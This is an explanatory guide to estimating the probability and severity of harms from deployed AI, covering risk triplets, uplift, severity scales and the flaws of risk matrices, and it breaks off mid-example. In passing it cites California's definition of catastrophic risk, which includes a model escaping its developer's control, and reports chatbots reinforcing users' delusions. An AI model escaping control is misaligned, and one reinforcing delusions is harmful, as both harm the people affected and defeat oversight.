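# Estimating how likely and how severe the harms of deployed AI are

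## What does it mean to estimate the likelihood and severity of a harm from deployed AI?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is deployed once people use it for real tasks, whether they are members of the public, a company's customers or the developer's own staff. Deployment-stage harm is harm that arises from that point on. Some of it comes from misuse, as when a criminal has a chatbot write fraudulent emails, and some from failure, as when an AI medical assistant gives the wrong dose. Some harm, such as a loss of public trust in news, builds up slowly and can't be traced to a single event. Estimating a harm means stating how likely it is among a given group of people over a given period, and how large it would be.

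Developers need these estimates to decide whether to release a system and with what safeguards, and regulators and outside reviewers need them to judge that decision. In the European Union, many large developers have promised to produce them. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, 2026). A company can show that it complies by following a voluntary code. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under Measure 3.4 of that chapter, signatories promise to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each "systemic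 risk", roughly a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*).

### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a source of possible harm. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981), which risk analysts still take their definitions from, gives the ocean as an example. The risk of crossing it is great in a rowboat and small in a liner, though the hazard is the same.

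*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sketches an AI case that runs from hazard to harm. The hazard is a model's ability to write code and convincing text. Moderately resourced criminal groups use it to harvest email addresses at small firms, generate ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and write messages that trick staff into letting it in. The event is a successful attack on a firm. The harm is the money and data the firm loses. Because AI reduces the skill and time each step takes, it can raise both the number of attacks and the share that succeed. But the hazard could exist for years without causing harm if no criminal group used the model or if most firms kept good backups.

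### Risk as a set of triplets

Kaplan and Garrick argued that anyone who asks about a risk is asking three things: what can go wrong, how likely that is, and what the consequences would be. One answer to all three is a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence. The risk is the full set of triplets, which they wrote as

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it does. In *The Words of Risk Analysis* (1997), Kaplan filled in one triplet by way of example: a fire or explosion, with a likelihood of 0.01%, that costs $100,000, injures two people, causes environmental problems and embarrasses the company. The consequence is often several quantities at once, as it is here, and weighing injuries against money takes a severity scale, which is a subject of its own. Kaplan also advised analysts to begin by writing down the scenario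 in which everything goes as planned. That is straightforward for a turbine. It is much less so for a general-purpose model, which people put to uses its developer never listed.

A triplet for the ransomware case might read: criminals lock the files of a small firm in a certain region; 0.45% per firm per year; €200,000. (These figures are invented, as are the others in the worked examples below.)

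### Probability, frequency and the need for a time window

People use "likelihood" to mean either frequency or probability. A frequency is a count from repeated trials, such as the number of successful attacks per thousand attempts. A probability, as Kaplan and Garrick use the term, is the degree of confidence that the evidence supports. To give the number a shared meaning, they proposed comparing it with a blind draw from a basket of lottery coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident in it as in drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower.

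Ransomware attacks happen often enough that an analyst can describe their likelihood as a frequency. The first AI-assisted attack to black out a national power grid would happen only once, so the analyst can give it only a probability. Kaplan considered an intermediate case the most general, in which events repeat, or could in principle, but nobody yet knows how often. The analyst then assigns probabilities to the possible frequencies, such as a 50% chance that attacks succeed fewer than 40 times a year and a 90% chance that they succeed fewer than 80 times.

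Neither kind of number is meaningful without a period and a population. The 0.45% above is one firm's chance of being attacked in one year. If attacks are independent, its chance over ten years is about 4.4%. If the region has 10,000 firms, the expected number attacked this year is 45, so it is almost certain that at least one will be. These figures all describe the same risk, but a reader who saw "0.45%" and one who saw "almost certain", with no period or population given, would get opposite impressions. Engineers usually avoid this by stating probability per year. TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* points out that expected loss is then measured in euros per year.

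### Chance, uncertainty and ignorance

Even if everyone knew that the true rate was 45 successful attacks a year, the yearly count would still vary by chance, falling between 32 and 58 in about nineteen years out of twenty. No amount of study would remove this variation. Uncertainty is the analyst's lack of knowledge about the true rate, such as whether it is 20 or 100, and better evidence would narrow that range.

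Uncertainty is the larger problem with AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to a shortage of historical data, outsiders' lack of access to the models, and the way developers build them. A model's behaviour comes from training on data, so its developers can't work it out from a design the way engineers can with an aircraft.

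Ignorance concerns scenarios that nobody has put on the list. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American analysis of nuclear accidents, said they were less worried about the accidents it covered than about those its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the same gap affects every alternative, including not building, so it cannot by itself settle which one to choose. They added that an analyst can put a category called "other" on the list and estimate its frequency like that of any other category, from the evidence that nothing in it has happened so far.

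An analyst can use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose the analyst considers three rates of unlisted disasters equally likely: once a year, once in ten years and once in a thousand years. Two years then pass without one. The probability of this is about 14% at the highest rate, 82% at the middle rate and 99.8% at the lowest. The revised probabilities of the three rates are therefore 7%, 42% and 51%. Two years without a disaster make the highest rate much less likely, but they hardly help to choose between the other two, which differ by a factor of a hundred.

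This seems a fair reply to the critics of reactors, because the decades of experience come from similar plants. It is weaker for AI because developers replace their models every few months, and two years with few incidents from older models are only partial evidence about a new model that can do more.

### Baseline, uplift and residual risk

Criminals were extorting small firms before they had language models. To find what AI adds, an analyst needs the baseline risk, meaning the risk that would exist without the AI system. Uplift is the increase over that baseline, either in what a person can do or in the resulting risk. Residual risk is whatever remains once safeguards are in place. The ransomware case, at €200,000 per successful attack, might look like this:

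| Situation | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Successful attacks a year | Expected loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (baseline) | 1,000 | 2% | 20 | €4 million |
| AI without safeguards | 1,500 | 3% | 45 | €9 million |
| AI with safeguards | 1,200 | 2.5% | 30 | €6 million |

Without safeguards, the uplift is 25 attacks, or €5 million, a year. Attempts and the success rate each rise by half, and because these increases multiply, losses more than double. With safeguards, the firms still face a residual risk of €6 million, of which €2 million is due to AI. A developer who reports the €2 million and an insurer who reports the €6 million are both right, so it helps to know which figure a document uses.

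Kaplan and Garrick expressed the role of safeguards as a rough equation, risk = hazard ÷ safeguards. Adding safeguards can make the risk arbitrarily small, but never zero. The EU Code reflects the same idea when it requires signatories to report how the risk with safeguards in place compares with the risk from the model at its full capability.

In practice, the baseline in the first row of the table is often the weak point. Touzet and colleagues note that baseline data are missing for many of the risks that AI increases. If the region had 30 successful attacks a year before AI instead of 20, the estimated uplift without safeguards would fall from 25 to 15, even though nobody had learned anything new about the model.

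### Expected loss and the exceedance curve

Expected loss is likelihood multiplied by severity, added up over all the scenarios. It turns a long list into one figure that a decision-maker can compare with the cost of a safeguard, but it hides the difference between frequent, moderate losses and rare, enormous ones. A 50% yearly chance of losing $2 million has an expected loss of $1 million a year, and so does a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of losing $100 billion. The first is a running cost that a company is almost sure to pay at least once in ten years. The second will probably never happen in the lifetime of anyone who works there, but few companies could cover the damage if it did. Kaplan and Garrick therefore called it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, and preferred "probability *and* consequence".

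Their alternative is a curve that gives, for every size of loss, the chance of a loss at least that large. Analysts now usually call it an exceedance curve. They build it by listing the scenarios in order of severity and adding up the probabilities, starting with the most severe. The example below assumes that at most one of the four events happens in a year.

| Scenario for a company's AI agent | Chance per year | Loss | Contribution to expected loss | Chance of a loss this large or larger |
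|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly issued refunds | 50% | $2 million | $1 million | 55.101% |
| Leak of customer records | 5% | $20 million | $1 million | 5.101% |
| Long outage at major clients | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 million | 0.101% |
| Collapse of a payment network | 0.001% | $100 billion | $1 million | 0.001% |

Each row contributes $1 million to the total expected loss of $4 million, so by that measure they all deserve equal attention. The last column shows how differently the losses would be felt. The bottom rows are the tail risk, meaning the risk from rare and very large outcomes, and their estimates are the least reliable. A yearly chance of 0.001% is too small to check against experience. If the true figure were 0.01%, which is also too small to notice, the total expected loss would rise from $4 million to $13 million.

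The Reactor Safety Study used curves of this kind to compare deaths from different man-made causes, such as air crashes and dam failures. A later review committee mainly criticized how uncertain the study's risk curves were. Kaplan and Garrick responded by drawing a family of curves instead of one, so that a reader could find, for instance, the frequency that the analyst is 90% confident the true one does not exceed. They accepted that the curves can be reduced to a single number, but only with "a great loss of information". When the curves for two systems cross, one system is more likely to cause small losses and the other is more likely to cause large ones, so somebody has to decide how much more the large losses matter before anyone can calculate which system is riskier.

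### Three formats for an estimate

Very few published estimates take the form of a curve, and Measure 3.4 of the Code does not require one. It allows qualitative, semi-quantitative and quantitative estimates. Its three example formats are a qualitative score, such as "moderate" or "critical"; a qualitative matrix, which rates probability and impact separately, such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high"; and a quantitative matrix, which gives a percentage range for probability and a range in euros for damage. The ransomware case with safeguards might be rated "moderate" in the first format, "probability: unlikely, impact: moderate" in the second, and "0.2–0.5% per firm per year, €100,000–€400,000 per attack" in the third.

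Semi-quantitative estimates fall between verbal descriptions and measurements because they assign numbers to judgements. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which uses standard scores to place threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on one grid.

Only the numerical version can be shown to be wrong. If attackers lock the files of 2% of firms next year, "0.2–0.5%" was a poor estimate, but "unlikely" could still be defended. Numbers can also give what Ziosi and colleagues describe as a false sense of precision, since writing a guess as a percentage doesn't make it more accurate. A wide range at least shows the uncertainty. Oddly, none of the Code's three examples includes a period or a population, so even the numerical one, "X–Y%", could be per year, per user or over the whole life of the model.

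Measure 3.4 calls for state-of-the-art methods, but a signatory can meet its format requirements with a single word. That freedom makes comparison hard. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* found that methods, baselines and reporting formats for biological risk differ between providers.

### Why a capability test is not a risk estimate

Most of what developers publish under the heading of risk consists of capability test results, such as how often a model answers virology questions correctly or breaks into a practice computer network. These tests measure a hazard. Touzet and colleagues treat capability scores as inputs to a risk model, with likelihood and harm as its outputs. The EU Code also separates these steps, with one measure for testing the model, another for tracing how harm could occur, and a third for estimating its probability and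 severity.

Most of what a test leaves out concerns people and their surroundings. Samwald and colleagues list several such factors as sources of risk: how many people use the model, how many might misuse it, what capacity and motivation those people have, and how vulnerable their targets are. A test score can also be a misleading measure of capability. Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model fewer attempts or poorer tools than real users will, which makes it look weaker than it is. Real tasks also tend to be messier than test tasks, which can make the model look stronger than it is.

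Suppose a model writes a convincing fraudulent email in 60% of test trials, and its developer offers it to 50 million people. If one user in 100,000 attempts fraud in a given year, there are 500 attempts. If mail filters and bank checks stop 90% of them, 50 succeed, and at €40,000 each the expected loss is €2 million a year. Either of two changes would reduce this loss without changing the model's test score. Better filters that stop 99% of attempts would cut it to €200,000 a year. Restricting the model to 200 users, with the same share of fraudsters and the original filters, would cut it to €8 a year.

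## How can the severity of very different harms be compared?

The worked examples so far measured nearly every loss in euros or dollars, which made the losses easy to add up. But an AI system can also kill people, expose their medical records or unfairly reject their job applications, and a regulator with limited staff has to decide which of these harms to deal with first. The usual tool is a severity scale, which sorts outcomes into a few levels so that a privacy breach and a financial loss can be ranked on the same scale.

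### Categories, levels and anchors

To build a scale, an analyst lists categories of harm, decides how many levels the scale will have, and writes an anchor for each level in each category. An anchor is a description or a number that raters use to decide which level an outcome belongs to.

Several AI scales take their categories from the AI Harm Framework of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hoffmann and Frase (2023) developed the framework in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, partly by annotating about 100 incidents. It separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as biased treatment or a violation of rights. Annotators agreed most consistently about deaths, but they often disagreed about whether any intangible harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish football club's AI camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of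 the ball, which could count as an inconvenience or as emotional distress. The framework has no severity levels, which Hoffmann and Frase left to later work.

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) provides a severity scale with ten categories, which a language model applies to incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. In spot checks, the model's ratings seemed to differ from a human's by one or two points for roughly 20% of incidents, more often where the scale's levels were defined in words. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now uses a version with 13 categories and five levels, and its developers say the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other. Mylius's scale was meant to rank harms within a category, and Mylius did not claim that a level in one category is equivalent to the same level in another.

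A later survey of experts needed more than that. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, drew on both earlier schemes for a rubric with ten areas of harm and five levels. MIT FutureTech, which published the full rubric, notes that respondents were to use the highest level whenever several types of harm were possible. That instruction works only if the levels mean roughly the same thing in every column. Three of the ten columns look like this:

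| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Identifiable data of up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Identifiable data of up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Data of over 1 million people, up to societal-level collapse |
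| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) defines severity levels by number of deaths, then sets equivalent amounts of other harms. Its six levels begin at 1, 20, 700, 40,000, 3.5 million and 500 million deaths. The boundaries come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers (21, then 21 × 34 = 714, then 714 × 55 = 39,270, and so on) and rounding. Each level is therefore wider than the one before, which the paper justifies on the grounds that AI harms can cascade through society. At the first level, one death corresponds to $10 million in damage or to 300 people out of work for at least a year.

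The conversion holds for most of the table, but two entries look like mistakes. The fourth level starts at $40 billion, although 40,000 deaths at $10 million each would equal $400 billion. The fifth level starts at 15,000 people out of work, which is fewer than the 12 million at which the fourth level starts.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, sets a single cut-off. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). In that incident, the model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft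 without meaningful human oversight.

The same event can rank very differently under the three schemes:

| Event | Survey rubric | Probabilistic Risk Assessment | SB 53, if of a listed kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 deaths, no other injuries | 3 of 5, substantial | 2 of 6, tragic | Below the cut-off |
| 60 deaths | 3 of 5, substantial | 2 of 6, tragic | Catastrophic |
| $2 billion of property damage | 4 of 5, severe | 2 of 6, tragic | Catastrophic |
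| 900,000 deaths | 4 of 5, severe | 4 of 6, devastating | Catastrophic |
| $120 billion of property damage | 5 of 5, catastrophic | 4 of 6, devastating (3 with the slip corrected) | Catastrophic |

The threshold for "catastrophic" is 51 deaths in California's definition, a million in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, and 500 million in the scale by Wisakanto and colleagues, which uses the term "globally catastrophic". Saeri and colleagues say such differences are one reason their survey produced higher probabilities than forecasting tournaments, one of which set the threshold at 800 million deaths.

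### Are the anchors equivalent?

In the survey rubric, 900,000 deaths rank below a loss of $120 billion. One way to check this ranking is to use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, scaled up to one death. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. That is the US Department of Transportation's current figure for analyses with a base year of 2025, from its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

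At $14.2 million per death, a million deaths are equivalent to $14.2 trillion, which is 142 times the $100 billion that the rubric puts at the same level. That $100 billion is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, which the rubric puts one level lower.

The mismatch arises because the bands for deaths and money have different widths. Level 3 starts at about 1 death or $1 million, and level 4 at about 100 deaths or $100 million, so both imply $1 million per death. Level 4 then spans a factor of 100 in money but a factor of 10,000 in deaths, from about 100 to a million. By the start of level 5, the implied value of a life has fallen to $10,000.

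The money columns also leave a gap between level 4, which ends at $10 billion, and level 5, which starts at $100 billion. A respondent thinking of a $50 billion loss could reasonably have called it severe or catastrophic.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their anchors might not be equivalent. They suggest that "authoritarian lock-in", another level 5 anchor, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also warn that small changes to the anchors could move some risks across the 10% threshold they use to compare probabilities of catastrophe. The survey can still be useful, but "catastrophic" in its results doesn't necessarily mean "more than a million deaths".

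SB 53 does better on this test. Its cut-offs of 50 people and a billion dollars imply $20 million per person, which is fairly close to the department's value. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft that set the cut-offs at 100 people and a billion dollars, or $10 million per person. The final version therefore gives lives twice as much weight relative to property. The law is cruder about injuries, since 51 serious injuries count the same as 51 deaths.

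### Converting everything to one unit

The obvious remedy for mismatched anchors is to convert every harm into money before assigning a severity level. Assessors can then add the amounts into a single expected loss. Anyone who disagrees with a conversion rate can replace it and recalculate.

A recent dispute in the United States shows how a harm can be left out of an analysis when it has no price. In January 2026, Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026) reported that the Environmental Protection Agency would stop putting a money value on the lives saved by limits on two air pollutants, because it considered its past valuations too uncertain. According to Carrier Management (2026), Kip Viscusi, who helped develop the government's method, said that ending such valuation would "undermine the rationale for all health, safety and environmental regulations".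 The agency's head replied that it would still consider lives saved. But Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* noted that a rule change on turbines contained no analysis of health benefits. The agency still gives the costs to companies in dollars.

The agency's concern about uncertainty is reasonable, and the method has other problems. The transport department raises the value it assigns to a life as real incomes rise, so the same method would put a lower price on a life in a poor country. The method also relies on people's choices about small risks to themselves, and multiplying the result by a million leaves out whatever else a society loses when a million people die at once. There is no comparable body of evidence on what people would pay to avoid discrimination or the loss of a free election.

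Measuring harm in healthy life-years lost avoids some of these problems. This measure adds the years lost to early death to the years lived in poor health, weighting the latter by how bad the condition is. Suppose an AI medical assistant's dosing errors kill 10 people who would each have had 40 more healthy years, and make 1,000 people ill for six months with a condition weighted at 0.2. The total is 400 + 100 = 500 healthy life-years lost. This includes illness that a count of deaths would miss, and it doesn't depend on income. But it gives less weight to an older person's death than to a child's, which many people reject, and it leaves out damage to property and violations of rights.

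Age is also contentious when harms are valued in money. According to PolicyRisk, in 2024 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a doubled value for the lives of people under 18, then withdrew it in February 2026.

### Scoring on several criteria

Multi-criteria scoring keeps the harms separate for longer. Assessors score each outcome from 0 to 100 on each criterion, where 100 is the worst outcome under consideration, and then decide how much each criterion should count. In this invented example, a regulator compares a series of dosing errors with a leak of medical records:

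| Criterion | Dosing errors | Records leak | Weights, panel A | Weights, panel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths and injuries | 80 | 5 | 60% | 30% |
| Financial loss | 20 | 50 | 20% | 20% |
| Privacy and rights | 10 | 90 | 20% | 50% |

Panel A gives the dosing errors 54 points and the leak 31. Panel B reverses the order, giving them 33 and 56.5. If the weight on money stays at 20%, the dosing errors rank as worse whenever deaths and injuries get more than about 45%. The method's main advantage is that the panels can now see exactly what they disagree about.

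It still involves trade-offs between lives and other goods, though. If 100 points means 500 deaths on the first criterion and 10 million exposed records on the third, panel A's weights make exposing all those records as bad as about 167 deaths. The panel may not have intended that exchange rate, so it is worth calculating the rate and asking the members whether they accept it. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) calls the same problem "implicit commensuration" when it arises in severity levels. It adds that thresholds favour harms that are easy to count, such as property damage, over diffuse ones.

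### What a single level hides

Gomez and colleagues tested a set of rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response on ten incidents. In one, users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. In another, roughly 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking while using ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's figures. Under the severity scale's numerical anchors, both cases reached level 3 in several categories but level 4 in none. The scale had no rule for combining categories, so the team relied on its own judgement of the overall harm when it escalated both cases.

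Raters can also underestimate small harms by treating each one as a separate incident. If a faulty AI billing agent overcharges 2 million customers by $400 each, every case is negligible on the survey rubric, but the $800 million total is severe. EU rules require financial firms to combine related computer incidents that share a root cause. SB 53 refers to "a single incident" and has no such provision, and MIT warns that its tracker misses diffuse harms such as lost jobs. Some harms have no separate incidents to combine. Gomez and colleagues suggest handling these the way banks handle fraud, accepting a certain level of loss as normal and acting when it rises above a set tolerance. That would require agreed categories and continuous data from developers, neither of which currently exists.

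It also matters whether a harm can be reversed. A bank can refund the overcharged customers, but nobody can make a leaked medical history secret again. Gomez and colleagues therefore assess reversibility separately, asking whether people can contain the harm, regain control, repair the technology and restore society to its earlier state.

Delayed harms are harder to handle. The survey covered 2025 to 2030, so an illness that an AI system causes in 2028 but doctors detect in 2035 might not be counted. Economists usually discount later losses, and at 3% a year, a $1 billion loss in 30 years is valued at about $410 million today. Whether to discount deaths in the same way is a moral question that can't be settled by assigning a severity level.

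A severity level also doesn't show who bears the harm. A $9,000 loss is negligible on the survey rubric whether the victim is a bank or a pensioner. Gomez and colleagues propose adjusting severity for vulnerable victims, such as children in faked sexual images or people with psychosis whose delusions a chatbot reinforces. Some developers already try to detect users' ages and signs of mental illness, so some of the information needed for this adjustment exists.

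### Heavy-tailed losses

Even when everyone agrees on a unit, past events can be a poor guide to how bad the next one will be. Some kinds of loss are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the total.

Suppose a type of AI failure costs $1 million in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $10 billion in the remaining one. The true average is about $11 million. An analyst with records of 100 failures has a 90% chance of seeing no $10 billion loss, and would then estimate the average at $1 million, about one-eleventh of the true figure. If the records include one such loss, the estimate jumps to about $101 million. The errors cancel out over many analysts, but any one of them will probably understate the risk.

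Real losses come in more than two sizes, and a common model for them is the Pareto distribution:

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α, for x ≥ m,

where m is the smallest loss counted and α sets how quickly large losses become rare. The average is αm / (α − 1) if α is above 1. With m at $1 million and α at 1.2, the average is $6 million, and losses above $100 million make up 40% of it. Only one event in 250 is that large, however, so about two-thirds of records with 100 events contain none.

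The average is also very sensitive to α. When α is 1.1, the average is $11 million instead of $6 million, and 100 events are rarely enough to tell the two values of α apart. When α is 1 or below, the formula gives an infinite average. Actual losses are finite, so the analyst has to set an upper limit, and the estimate then depends mostly on that limit.

A fault in a model used by millions of people can affect all of them at once, which is a reason to expect heavy tails in AI harms. An analyst can supplement the record of past losses with scenarios for losses larger than any so far, and publish an exceedance curve alongside the average.

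Severity levels can again hide the most extreme outcomes. The survey's top level runs from a million deaths to human extinction. If 99% of the events at that level killed 1 million people and 1% killed 8 billion, the average would be about 81 million deaths, far above the level's minimum. Saeri and colleagues also average the level numbers to give each risk a mean severity out of 5. On that measure, a risk certain to reach level 3 scores the same as one with equal chances of level 1 and level 5. If level 1 means almost no loss, level 3 means $10 million and level 5 means $1 trillion, the first risk has an expected loss of $10 million and the second about $500 billion.

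## When do risk matrices help, and when do they mislead?

A severity scale leaves out how likely a harm is. A risk matrix includes both, in a grid with likelihood bands on one side and severity bands on the other. The cell where a harm lands sets its priority. Health services, oil companies and governments all use matrices, and the EU Code accepts them as a format for reporting systemic risks. But critics have shown that matrices can put risks in the wrong order, in some cases more often than a coin toss would.

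### Building and reading a matrix

Oil companies routinely use risk matrices. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices*, which summarises work by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes the usual procedure. A team chooses the bands and colours, lists what could go wrong, estimates the chance and loss for each outcome, places each in a cell, and then deals with them in order of priority. Green usually means acceptable, yellow means "monitor, reduce if possible", and red means the company must act.

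A small matrix for a company's AI products might look like this. The figures in brackets are the expected losses that can fall in each cell, which a normal matrix leaves out.

| Chance per year | Loss of $1–10 million | Loss of $10–100 million | Loss of $100 million–$1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–100% | Medium ($100,000–$10 million) | High ($1–100 million) | High ($10 million–$1 billion) |
| 1–10% | Low ($10,000–$1 million) | Medium ($100,000–$10 million) | High ($1–100 million) |
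| 0.1–1% | Low ($1,000–$100,000) | Low ($10,000–$1 million) | Medium ($100,000–$10 million) |

People who can't agree whether a chance is 2% or 6% can still agree on the "1–10%" band of a risk matrix, so a team can often fill in the grid in one meeting with very little data. Everyone then has the same picture of the risks. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) said the process was valuable in itself because it gets staff talking about what could go wrong and how prepared they are. But Thomas and colleagues looked for published studies showing that matrices lead to better decisions and found none.

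### The matrix in the Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI framework

The Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) for AI framework, whose severity levels appeared earlier, has a much larger matrix. Assessors describe a scenario, estimate the chance that it happens within a set period, such as one year or five, and read off a risk level from 0 to 9. Most of the likelihood bands span a factor of ten, and each comes with familiar comparisons. For example, a given person's chance of being struck by lightning this year falls in the band from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million.

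| Chance in the period | 1+ deaths | 20+ | 700+ | 40,000+ | 3.5 million+ | 500 million+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
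| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

An attack with a 0.3% chance of killing 2,000 people would be at level 5. A ninth band, for chances below 1 in a trillion, always gives level 0. Chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion have no band, which looks like an oversight.

Wisakanto and colleagues chose broad bands to avoid false precision. They also designed the method to be cautious. Team members whose estimates differ widely compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that holds up. One scenario can have several pairs of likelihood and severity, but the final report card shows only the highest risk level for each group of system features.

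Taking the maximum stops a serious scenario from disappearing into an average, but fifty scenarios at level 6 then look the same as one. PRA for AI's website, *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, therefore tells assessors to read the report card alongside a second grid that counts the scenarios in each cell. When Wisakanto and colleagues released their paper in 2025, the workbook was in early user testing and they had not yet published case studies, so it was too early to know whether two teams would give the same model the same levels.

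### Why matrices put some harms in the wrong order

Suppose the AI company's list includes harm A, with a 9% chance of a $90 million loss, and harm B, with an 11% chance of an $11 million loss. Both losses belong in the middle column of the company's matrix, but B's probability is just above the 10% line and A's is just below it, so B rates high and A only medium. Yet A's expected loss is $8.1 million and B's is $1.21 million, so the matrix ranks the smaller risk higher.

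Harms in the same cell can differ even more. A's cell also covers a 1% chance of losing $10 million, an expected loss of $100,000. At the cell's opposite corner, the expected loss is close to $10 million, nearly 100 times as much, but both harms get the same rating.

*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) showed that such problems are built into the method. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains why with a picture. A curve through every combination of chance and loss that has the same expected loss must slope downwards, because a larger loss needs a smaller chance to give the same product. The edges of the cells are horizontal and vertical, so the curve cuts through cells instead of following their borders. Wherever a medium cell touches a high one, part of the medium cell lies above some curve and part of the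 high cell lies below it. The matrix ranks harms in that part of the medium cell below harms in that part of the high cell, even though their expected loss is greater.

Cox then set three modest conditions for a risk matrix. Every harm in a red cell should be a larger risk than every harm in a green cell. A small change in a harm shouldn't move it straight from green to red. Equal risks should get the same colour, at least at the two extremes. If a three-by-three matrix has equal bands starting from zero, only one colouring meets all three conditions. The left column and the bottom row are green, the top right cell is red and the other three cells are yellow. The bottom row covers chances up to 33%, so a 30% chance of the worst possible loss is green.

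Even this matrix reliably ranks few pairs of harms. It is certain to order two harms correctly only when one is red and the other is green. If harms are spread evenly over the grid, about 12% of random pairs meet this condition (2 × 1/9 × 5/9). Cox gave less than 10% as an example of the share of pairs that typical matrices let a user compare correctly and unambiguously.

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, retells an example from Cox based on a military standard. One fault leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency band, but the second gets the higher rating because a single ten-pound leak looks more severe. The first fault actually loses more fuel, 52.5 pounds a week compared with ten pounds from the other.

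The PRA matrix can produce much larger reversals. It puts a 2% chance of 25 deaths at level 5, with an expected toll of half a death, and a 0.009% chance of 3 million deaths at level 4, with an expected toll of 270. This happens because the bands are unequal in width. One step down in likelihood divides the chance by ten, while one step up in severity multiplies the deaths by between 20 and 143, yet over much of the grid, taking both steps leaves the level unchanged. The reversals matter a great deal if readers take level 5 to mean more expected harm than level 4, but less if they treat the levels as a rough guide to urgency.

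Many organisations number their bands from 1 to 5 and multiply the numbers. Krisper points out that these numbers only rank the bands, like places in a race, so their product has no clear meaning. Suppose one harm scores 2 for likelihood and 5 for severity, and another scores 4 and 3. The products are 10 and 12, so the second harm looks worse. Some organisations number the bands the other way, with 1 as the worst. The same harms then score 4 × 1 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the first harm looks worse because low scores are now bad. Thomas and colleagues examined 30 oil-industry papers and found that five numbered their bands with 1 as the worst.

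### When a coin toss would do better

Cox's most serious criticism concerns harms whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. Vatanpour and colleagues illustrate the argument with a two-by-two matrix. Suppose the dividing lines are at a 50% chance and a $50 million loss. Harms above both lines are rated high, harms below both are rated low, and the rest are rated medium. Suppose also that for every harm on the list, the chance in per cent and the loss in millions of dollars add up to 75.

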